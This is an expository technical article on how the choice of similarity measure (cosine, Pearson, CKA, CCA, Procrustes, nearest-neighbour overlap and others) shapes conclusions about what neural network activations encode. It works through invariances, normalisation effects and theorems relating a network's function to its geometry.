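# How the choice of similarity measure changes what neural network activations appear to encode

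## Hidden activations and the measures used to compare them

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers into a new list. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden activations, and everything the network computes about an input passes through them. What these numbers represent is learned in training rather than chosen by people, so researchers often compare activations to find out what a network encodes. They check whether "cat" and "dog" produce similar lists, whether the tenth layer's activations resemble the eleventh's, or whether two separately trained networks arrange the same inputs in the same way.

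Comparing activations requires a similarity measure, a rule that turns two activations, or two sets of activations, into a score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) observes that common measures disagree even on whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. They disagree because each measure discards part of the activations and weights the rest differently. A high score can therefore result from what the network computes or from how the measure is calculated.

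### From tokens to predictions

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on each token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this picture: every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

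$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward part transforms each position separately. The vector $h_\ell$ has $d$ coordinates, where $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per unit.

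The running sum tends to grow as layers add to it, so a normalisation layer rescales each vector before the attention and feed-forward parts use it. Two versions dominate. LayerNorm standardises a vector's coordinates against each other, and RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), only divides by their root mean square:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

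Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ coordinates of $x$, and the gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number does not change the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Adding the same number to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the network's last normalised activation into a score for each token. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token: $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L))$.

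Normalisation matters when comparing activations because it changes which of their features the next computation receives. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million Wikipedia tokens through seven language models and measured the vectors before and after each normalisation layer. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the average length before normalisation was 111, with a maximum of 4,758. After the first normalisation in each layer, the average was 49 and the maximum 71. A Euclidean comparison of raw activations therefore depends heavily on lengths that the attention and feed-forward parts never receive. Length still has some effect, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that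 of a short one.

Normalisation also changes a vector's direction. Gupta and colleagues found average angles of 11 to 49 degrees, depending on the model, between a vector and its normalised version. The average for Llama-3-8B was about 20 degrees. That model uses RMSNorm, which would only rescale a vector if it had no gains, so the whole rotation comes from the gains. Two analysts who both report "the cosine at layer 12" have therefore compared different vectors if one measured before the normalisation and the other after it.

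### Comparing two activations

Researchers use similarity measures for two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is comparing two activations within a single space, such as the vectors for two tokens at the same layer of the same model. Coordinate 5 belongs to the same unit in both vectors, so they can be compared coordinate by coordinate. The second is comparing two whole representations, where a representation is the matrix of one layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input. If the two matrices come from different networks, coordinate 5 of one has no counterpart in the other, so the measure can't rely on matching coordinates.

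For two activations $x$ and $y$, the simplest score is the dot product, $x\cdot y = \sum_i x_i y_i$. It grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out, and Euclidean distance measures the gap between the two points:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad \lVert x-y\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

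Expanding the square relates Euclidean distance to cosine similarity: $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$. If both vectors have length 1, this becomes $2 - 2\cos(x,y)$. The two measures therefore rank neighbours in the same order on unit vectors, but they can give opposite orders on raw activations.

Adding the same vector to two activations generally changes their cosine similarity but never their Euclidean distance. Stretching either activation changes only the distance, and rotating the whole space changes neither measure.

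Pearson correlation is the cosine after one extra step. It subtracts from each vector the mean of that vector's own coordinates:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}, \qquad \bar x = \frac1d\sum_i x_i.$$

Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, treat the 300 coordinates of a word vector as 300 observations of a single variable. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are equal when the mean of each vector's coordinates is zero. In the three sets of word vectors they examined, only 0.03% of these means exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so the two measures gave practically the same scores.

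The same holds, roughly, inside most of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested. In their geometric account, LayerNorm removes a vector's component along the all-ones direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, scales the remainder to unit length and multiplies by $\sqrt d$. Removing that component is the same as subtracting the mean $\bar x$, as Pearson correlation does, so the Pearson correlation between two vectors is the cosine between their LayerNorm outputs before the gains and biases. In six of the seven models, the activations were on average within about 1.3 degrees of perpendicular to the all-ones direction before the subtraction, which therefore had almost nothing to remove. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the average angle was 101 degrees. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives conditions under which earlier linear layers can absorb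 the subtraction, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions.

Pearson's subtraction is easy to confuse with centring. Pearson subtracts the vector's own mean from all $d$ coordinates, while centring subtracts from each coordinate its mean over a dataset of activations. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 is 100 for every token. It raises the vector's own mean by only 0.024, so Pearson leaves almost all of it in place, whereas centring removes it entirely. Switching from cosine to Pearson therefore does almost nothing to reduce the effect of a large constant coordinate.

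Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. No rank can exceed $d$, which limits the influence of extreme coordinates. Ranking preserves the order of the coordinates but discards the size of the gaps between them.

### A three-coordinate example

Suppose three activations are $u=(10,1,0)$, $w=(10,-1,0)$ and $v=(14,1,0)$. The first coordinate is large in all three. The vectors $u$ and $w$ differ only in the sign of the second coordinate, while $u$ and $v$ differ only in the first coordinate.

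| Measure | $u$ and $w$ | $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 4 |
| Cosine without the first coordinate | −1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance without the first coordinate | 2 | 0 |

For $u$ and $w$, the dot product is $100 - 1 = 99$ and each squared length is 101, so the cosine is $99/101$, or about 0.98. It is this high because both vectors have 10 as their first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases, because a coordinate on which two vectors agree adds nothing to their distance.

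For $u$ and $v$, the problem is with Euclidean distance. It is 4, twice the distance between $u$ and $w$, and all of it comes from the large coordinate. So a coordinate with a large mean inflates cosine, while a coordinate with a large variance dominates Euclidean distance. Trained language models contain both kinds of coordinate, which researchers call rogue dimensions.

Centring corrects only for the mean. If the dataset contains only $u$ and $w$, the mean is $(10,0,0)$, and subtracting it brings their cosine to −1. With all three vectors, the mean is $(11.3, 0.3, 0)$, and centring lowers the cosine between $u$ and $v$ from almost 1 to −0.76, although they differ only in the first coordinate. Even after the shared offset is removed, the variance of the large coordinate still controls the cosine.

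Translation, which adds a fixed vector to every activation, leaves Pearson correlation unchanged only when that vector has the same number in every position. Adding $(-10,0,0)$ to both $u$ and $w$, for example, changes their Pearson correlation from 0.99 to −1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a standard survey of several dozen measures, incorrectly lists Pearson correlation as unaffected by any translation. Its entry for rotation has a similar error, since rotating the activations changes how they lie relative to the all-ones direction that Pearson removes.

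### Comparing two representations

Let $X$ be an $n\times p$ matrix of one layer's activations on $n$ inputs, and $Y$ an $n\times q$ matrix of activations on the same inputs from another layer or another network. Row $i$ of each matrix corresponds to input $i$, but the columns of $X$ and $Y$ don't correspond to each other, and $p$ may differ from $q$. Each measure therefore has to ignore some differences between $X$ and $Y$. The transformations that leave a measure's score unchanged are called its invariances. The four most important are shifting all activations by a fixed vector, multiplying them all by one positive number, rotating the space (here including reflections and any reordering of the units), and applying an arbitrary invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others.

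Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the columns by working with pairs of inputs. For each representation it computes the distance between every two rows, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ numbers, and then it correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\{\text{dist}(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\text{dist}(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

RSA comes from neuroscience, where its inventors used Pearson correlation to compare rows and Spearman correlation to compare the lists. As Khaous and Wisniewski stress in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), RSA leaves both choices to the analyst. In their own study of speech models, they use cosine distance for the models and Euclidean distance for the acoustic measurements of vowels. Two papers that both report "RSA" may have computed quite different things, and each result is subject to the weaknesses of the distance used.

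Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from pairs of inputs, but uses similarities and fixes how to compare them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two rows. Computing it for all pairs gives an $n\times n$ matrix $K$ for the first representation and $L$ for the second. With $H = I - \frac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, the matrix that performs centring, the score is

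$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\,\text{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices, each treated as one long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Linear CKA uses the dot product as its kernel, so $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already have mean zero, the formula reduces to

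$$\text{CKA}_{\text{linear}}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. Comparing how two networks relate inputs to one another therefore comes to the same thing as comparing all their units pairwise. It also means that columns with large variance contribute most.

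The radial-basis-function (RBF) version uses the kernel $k(x_i,x_j) = \exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for nearby points and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between activation vectors, so multiplying all activations by ten doesn't change the score, as it would with a fixed bandwidth.

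Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is older. On centred data it looks for one weighted combination of the columns of $X$ and one of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a next pair uncorrelated with the previous ones, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \text{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i), \qquad Xa_i \perp Xa_j,\quad Yb_i \perp Yb_j \quad\text{for } j<i.$$

CCA is usually summarized by the mean of the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ or of their squares. Because the weights can undo any invertible linear map, CCA is invariant to all such maps. As a result, once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, all full-rank representations get the same score, which is one reason CKA replaced CCA.

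Procrustes distance keeps the coordinates and looks for the best fit. It rotates $X$ onto $Y$ as closely as possible and reports the mismatch that remains:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the right-hand form also works when the two layers have different widths. Without preprocessing, shifting or rescaling one representation can change the distance. Ding and colleagues first centre each representation and divide it by its Frobenius norm, which removes both effects and keeps the squared distance between 0 and 2. Papers do not always describe this preprocessing, even though it changes the measure.

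Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) keeps only local structure. For each input $i$ it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each representation, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Klabunde and colleagues define a Jaccard version of mKNN, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two sets' union. If two representations share five of ten neighbours for every input, mKNN is 0.50 and the Jaccard score is 0.33. The two scores are not interchangeable, although for a single input either can be calculated from the other.

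The table gives the invariances of each measure. "Yes" means that the score stays the same when the transformation applies to either representation.

| Measure | Shift | Uniform scale | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with cosine distance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RBF CKA | yes | if the bandwidth scales with the data | yes | no |
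| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procrustes, raw | no | no | yes | no |
| Procrustes, centred and rescaled | yes | yes | yes | no |
| mKNN with Euclidean neighbours | yes | yes | yes | no |
| mKNN with cosine neighbours | no | yes | yes | no |

Four of the rows have identical entries, or five if the RBF bandwidth scales with the data. Those measures can still disagree sharply, because invariances determine which differences a measure ignores but not how it weights the rest. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, and mKNN gives no weight to anything beyond the $k$-th neighbour.

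### What it would take for a score to reflect computation

Functional similarity is agreement in what networks output, or in what can be computed from their activations. Neither functional nor geometric similarity implies the other. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Two networks that behave alike may still have dissimilar representations. Ding and colleagues therefore require a measure's score to respond to changes that affect what a network does, and only to those changes.

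The three vectors from the example show why geometry alone cannot meet that requirement. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes only the second coordinate. It outputs 1 for $u$, −1 for $w$ and 1 for $v$, so it does not distinguish $u$ from $v$. A unit that takes only the first coordinate outputs 10, 10 and 14 for the same vectors, so it does not distinguish $u$ from $w$. Which activations are similar for the network therefore depends on the weights that come after them, and none of the measures above takes those weights as input.

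Checking which coordinates have a weight attached is not enough either, because normalization can let a coordinate change a unit's input without any weight connecting the two. An RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1, placed before the unit that takes the second coordinate, would divide $u$ by 5.80 and $v$ by 8.10 because of the large coordinate. The unit would then receive 0.172 for $u$ and 0.123 for $v$, a drop of 28%.

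Similarity under a given measure reflects a network's computation when two conditions hold. Later layers must use the differences that the measure counts, and changing only those differences must change the network's behaviour. Tracing weights and normalisation layers can support the first condition. The second needs an intervention such as ablation, which removes part of the network or holds it fixed, because one later layer may respond to a difference and another may cancel that response. If the similarity score is high, anything the measure discards or gives little weight must also have little effect on what the network does.

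## Mathematical results: how far a network's function fixes its geometry

Later layers receive an activation only through the weights they apply to it. If the activation changes and those weights change to match, the output stays the same. Let $h$ be a layer's activation and $W$ the weight matrix of the next layer. For every invertible matrix $A$,

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh.$$

A network with activations $Ah$ and weights $WA^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, but the cosines and distances between its activations are usually different. $A$ preserves all cosines only if it is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling, and all distances only if it is a pure rotation. How much we can learn about a network's function from its geometry depends on which matrices $A$ the architecture permits and which one training produces.

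### Two networks with one function

Suppose a layer produces three activations, $a=(1,2)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $c=(0,2)$, and the next layer has one unit with weights $(2,3)$. The unit outputs 8, 2 and 6. If $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by 4, the activations become $(4,2)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the weights become $(0.5,3)$, and the outputs are still 8, 2 and 6.

| | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
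| Cosine before | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cosine after | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Euclidean distance before | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance after | 2 | 4 |

Before the change, the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$ on both measures. Afterwards it is $b$.

In general, the cosine after the change equals a cosine computed on the old activations with a different inner product:

$$\cos_A(x,y) = \frac{x^\top G\,y}{\sqrt{x^\top G\,x}\,\sqrt{y^\top G\,y}}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

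In the example, $G$ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal. Every positive-definite $G$ comes from some $A$, so choosing coordinates for a layer amounts to choosing an inner product. One proposal, the causal inner product, derives the inner product from the unembedding matrix. The coordinates can be chosen very freely, because an invertible map can send any $d$ linearly independent activations to any other $d$ linearly independent vectors. But it can't change which activations lie on a common line or plane, or what a linear readout can compute from them.

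*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) bases a general warning on this argument. In physics, gauge freedom means that a description can change while everything observable stays the same. Cain trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, applied an invertible matrix to its hidden activations and put the inverse into the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, and no output score moved by more than about 0.000015. The cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average. For the ten nearest neighbours of each input, the Jaccard overlap before and after was 0.72. If the overlap is similar for every input, about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same, so about 16% changed, rather than the 28% that Cain infers from the score.

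A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave similar results. Cain then varied how unevenly $A$ stretched the space. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of the inputs had a different nearest neighbour, and the predictions were again identical.

Cain chose these matrices by hand, so the experiments confirm the algebra but do not show whether training would ever produce such a network. They also relax the architecture's constraints. If $h$ is the output of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then $Ah$ may contain negative numbers, which no ReLU can output. Cain names residual connections and normalisation layers as further constraints that the experiments did not cover.

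### Which changes of coordinates an architecture permits

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) found the invertible matrices $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$ for all $x$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible $A$ qualifies. With a sigmoid, $A$ can only reorder the units, while with a ReLU it can also multiply each unit by its own positive number.

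Reordering units doesn't change cosine similarities, but multiplying units by different numbers does. The worked example multiplies one unit by 4 and has no negative activations, so it applies to ReLU networks unchanged.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the result on a convolutional network. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. After retraining, random transformations of the permitted kind, which alter cosines, had reduced accuracy much less than random rotations, which preserve the cosines of the transformed layer.

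In a transformer's residual stream, by contrast, $A$ is tightly restricted. All layers share the stream, so they must share one $A$. Normalisation rules out uneven stretches because they change the root mean square, which rotations preserve. The normalisation gains restrict $A$ further. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that as long as the gains are not merged into other weights, the only rotations allowed under RMSNorm are reorderings of the coordinates with arbitrary sign flips. Under LayerNorm, the coordinates can still be reordered, but their signs can only be flipped all together.

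*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes absorbing the gains into the next linear layers as an exact conversion. After that conversion, the network can compute the same function with its residual stream rotated in any way. None of these maps changes a cosine or a Euclidean distance, though sign flips do change Pearson and Spearman correlations. Cain's argument therefore gives little reason to distrust a cosine measured in the residual stream itself.

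Sweeney checked the theorem on seven models by relabelling their coordinates in permitted ways, and no output score changed by more than 0.00013. Independent sign flips, which GPT-2's LayerNorm does not permit, changed that model's scores by 105.8. The theorem covers only changes of coordinates that each part of the network can absorb, not every network with the same outputs.

Elsewhere in a transformer there is more freedom:

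- **After the gains.** Multiply one gain by 4, divide by 4 the weights that the next layers apply to that coordinate, and the output is unchanged. A cosine measured before the normalisation layer is safe from this rescaling, but one measured after the gains is not.
- **Queries and keys.** An attention head multiplies each activation by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and by $W_K$ to get a key, and the dot products of queries with keys decide where the head attends. As *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) sets out, the training loss depends on these matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Without position encodings, any invertible matrix can go into one and its inverse into the other, so the cosine between two keys is as free as in Cain's experiments. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, narrow the choice.

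Training with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, can also narrow the range of possible geometries. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights have norm $s$ and its outgoing weights have norm $t$, then multiplying the first by $\alpha$ and the second by $1/\alpha$ gives a penalty of $\alpha^2s^2 + t^2/\alpha^2$, which is smallest when the rescaled norms are equal. Weight decay therefore determines one scale for each unit, but for a reason unrelated to which inputs are alike.

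### Cosine similarity in matrix factorisation, and a defence of it

The best-known case against cosine comes from recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Let $X$ be the table of users' past choices. The user vectors are the rows of $XE$ and the item vectors are the rows of $Q$. Two common training objectives differ only in their penalty:

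$$\lVert X - XEQ^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert EQ^\top\rVert_F^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert X - XEQ^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert XE\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Q\rVert_F^2\right).$$

Replacing $E$ by $ED$ and $Q$ by $QD^{-1}$, where $D$ is any invertible diagonal matrix, leaves the product $EQ^\top$ unchanged. Every prediction and the entire first objective therefore stay the same, but the cosines between items can change.

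The effect is most extreme when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product is then $VSV^\top$, where $S$ is diagonal and the rows of $V$ are perpendicular. If $E = VS$ and $Q = V$, the item vectors are the rows of $V$, so any two different items have a cosine of 0, however many users chose both. If $E = V$ and $Q = VS$, the item cosines are different, and the cosines between users equal those of the raw data.

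In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, Steck and colleagues kept 50 dimensions and tried several moderate choices of $D$. The resulting cosine similarities between items differed greatly in how clearly they showed the clusters.

The second objective penalises the two matrices separately, as weight decay does. This fixes the solution up to a rotation, so its cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of item similarity. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers are regularised differently. This is a conjecture, since their proofs and simulations cover only linear models.

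Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but not the general warning. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling by $D^{-1}$ generally breaks that constraint, so the optimiser could not have reached the rescaled solution. The constraint has to apply during training. Dividing by length afterwards does not change the cosine similarities, because cosine already divides by length. The stretched activations in the worked example would still give 0.89 and 0.45.

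Several widely used models do train with vectors normalised to unit length, so cosine is part of what their training optimises. CLIP, for instance, normalises its image and caption vectors before computing the loss, so training directly raises the cosine of matching pairs. Bouhsine also lists sentence-transformers, which embed whole sentences, and face-recognition models trained with angular losses.

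The proof has a gap. Bouhsine argues that no $D$ other than the identity can keep all the vectors at length 1, but stretching one coordinate can offset shrinking another. For example, the vectors $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine to 0.5.

The conclusion holds once there are enough vectors in general position. For diagonal matrices with positive entries, $k$ vectors in $k$ dimensions are enough. Ruling out every invertible map other than a rotation takes $k(k+1)/2$ vectors, or about 131,000 for 512 dimensions. A large training set easily contains that many.

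Bouhsine generalises the argument into an "alignment principle" between objective and measure. The wording is slightly off, because it would also admit objectives that are invariant to transformations that change the measure, which is the fault in Steck's first objective. The argument supports a narrower principle, that any transformation that leaves the objective unchanged should also leave the measure unchanged. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a unique cosine can still be uninformative.

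Hidden layers meet only half of what the defence requires. RMSNorm puts each vector on a sphere before the learned gains are applied, and together with the shared residual stream this fixes the coordinates up to a rotation. But nothing in a language model's loss rewards similar inputs for having a high cosine at layer 12. Attention does compare pairs of activations, but it computes $h_i^\top W_QW_K^\top h_j$ from the normalised vectors. The learned matrix $W_QW_K^\top$ can give one direction a large weight and another none, whereas cosine weights all directions equally. Bouhsine concedes much of this, listing deep networks with batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay among the cases where Steck and colleagues are right.

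### What the cosine between two unembeddings determines

Adding the same vector $v$ to every unembedding in a language model also leaves its output probabilities unchanged. If $f$ is the final normalised activation and $g_y$ is the unembedding of token $y$ (its row in $W_U$), the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f\cdot g_y)$. Adding $v$ multiplies each of these terms by $\exp(f\cdot v)$, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum.

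Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that adding the same vector to every unembedding can give any two chosen labels a cosine of 1 or −1 without changing any probabilities. For example, let two labels have unembeddings $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0,1)$, with a cosine of 0. Adding $(-0.5,-0.5)$ to all unembeddings turns these two into $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Adding $(1,-2)$ instead gives $(2,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$, which point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1.

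Centring the unembeddings removes this ambiguity, but Nielsen shows that two labels can still both be probable for the same input when their unembeddings have a low cosine, even if the lengths are fixed. For example, three unembeddings of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other are centred, and every pair has a cosine of −0.5. An activation of length 5 pointing directly away from the third gives the first two labels scores of 2.5 and the third a score of −5, so the first two each have a probability of almost exactly one half.

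The theorem applies only to unembeddings, and it requires that they can be shifted freely. In models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens, the shift would also change the input embeddings.

Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosines between all differences of unembeddings determine which label rankings a softmax classifier can produce, and that the cosines between the unembeddings themselves do not. Label $i$ ranks above label $j$ exactly when $f\cdot(g_i-g_j)>0$, so the ranking depends on differences between unembeddings, which don't change when the same vector is added to every unembedding.

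The cosines between unembeddings don't determine which labels a network can rank first. Suppose three labels have unembeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and a fourth has $(1,1)$. The fourth label ranks first for the activation $f=(1,1)$. Shortening its unembedding to $(0.4,0.4)$ changes no cosine, but it puts the vector inside the triangle formed by the other three, so the label cannot rank first for any activation.

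A sigmoid classifier decides on each label separately, by whether $f\cdot g_y$ is positive. Nielsen and Grivas find that for this classifier, the ordinary pairwise cosines do determine which combinations of labels are possible. So whether the cosines are informative depends on the classifier's output function.

### When two networks give nearly the same predictions

The results so far start from one network and build others with the same outputs. One can also start from two networks with equal outputs and ask what their representations must share. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a known theorem that answers this for the last layer. If two softmax models of equal width give identical probabilities on every input, and their activations and unembeddings span the whole space, their final activations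 differ only by an invertible linear map. They describe the equivalent question for earlier layers as an open problem.

Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem does not extend to models that only nearly agree. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models whose activations formed the same clusters in different arrangements, then lengthened the unembeddings. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the models' activations never rose above 0.001. Nearly impossible labels contribute almost nothing to KL divergence, so the geometry behind those labels can differ while the divergence stays small.

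A stricter comparison of outputs does constrain the geometry. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' scores before the softmax are close enough, their final activations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. KL divergence also bounds the squared distance between the scores, but only weakly, because the divergence is multiplied by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that either model assigns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this factor is at least 23 million. In the paper's distillation experiments, where a student model learns to copy a teacher, students trained on KL divergence kept less of the teacher's linear structure than students trained on the scores.

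### Robustness and minimality as constraints

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve completely. Its hidden activation is $h=W_1x$ and its output is $W_2W_1x$. They described every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. For most of these solutions, the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. In one network, trained to place items in a hierarchy, they made the hidden activations form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

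The separation also works the other way, since two networks with identical hidden activations can have different readouts $W_2$.

Two types of solution are much more constrained. The first minimizes $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where the columns of $X$ are now the training inputs, so the first term measures the size of the hidden activations. The second minimizes the sum of squared weights. In both, the training data determine the hidden activations up to a rotation, and therefore every cosine and distance between them. The two geometries still differ. In the hierarchy task, the first type of solution gave similarities that follow the hierarchy, while the second gave similarities that reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

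Braun and colleagues then asked what could push a network toward such solutions. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs cannot, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights can, because errors in $W_2$ increase the loss more when the hidden activations are large, and errors in $W_1$ increase it more when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the extra loss grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, which is the first of the two quantities above. If a linear layer produced the activations in the worked example, this quantity would be 23 for the original network and 49.25 for the stretched one, so the stretched network would be more sensitive to weight noise even though both compute the same function.

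A network with ReLUs gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rearranged the activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any image in the training set. They could also change cosines and distances without changing the outputs at all, for example by adding units with no outgoing weights, although this is not an invertible map of the original space. When noise was added to the weights, networks with these extra units lost accuracy faster than the originals.

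Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, rule out such padding by assumption and conclude instead that two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task must align. They define a task as hard if it requires a layer to use many of its units' nonlinearities. A layer is minimal, roughly, if no unit duplicates what others do.

The argument relies mainly on the fact that a ReLU unit bends the function where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove a bend. If the layers of two networks match linearly both before and after the nonlinearity, the bends must be in the same places, so the individual units must correspond. A second theorem starts from a linear match at the final layer and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. It holds for all parameter settings except a set of measure zero.

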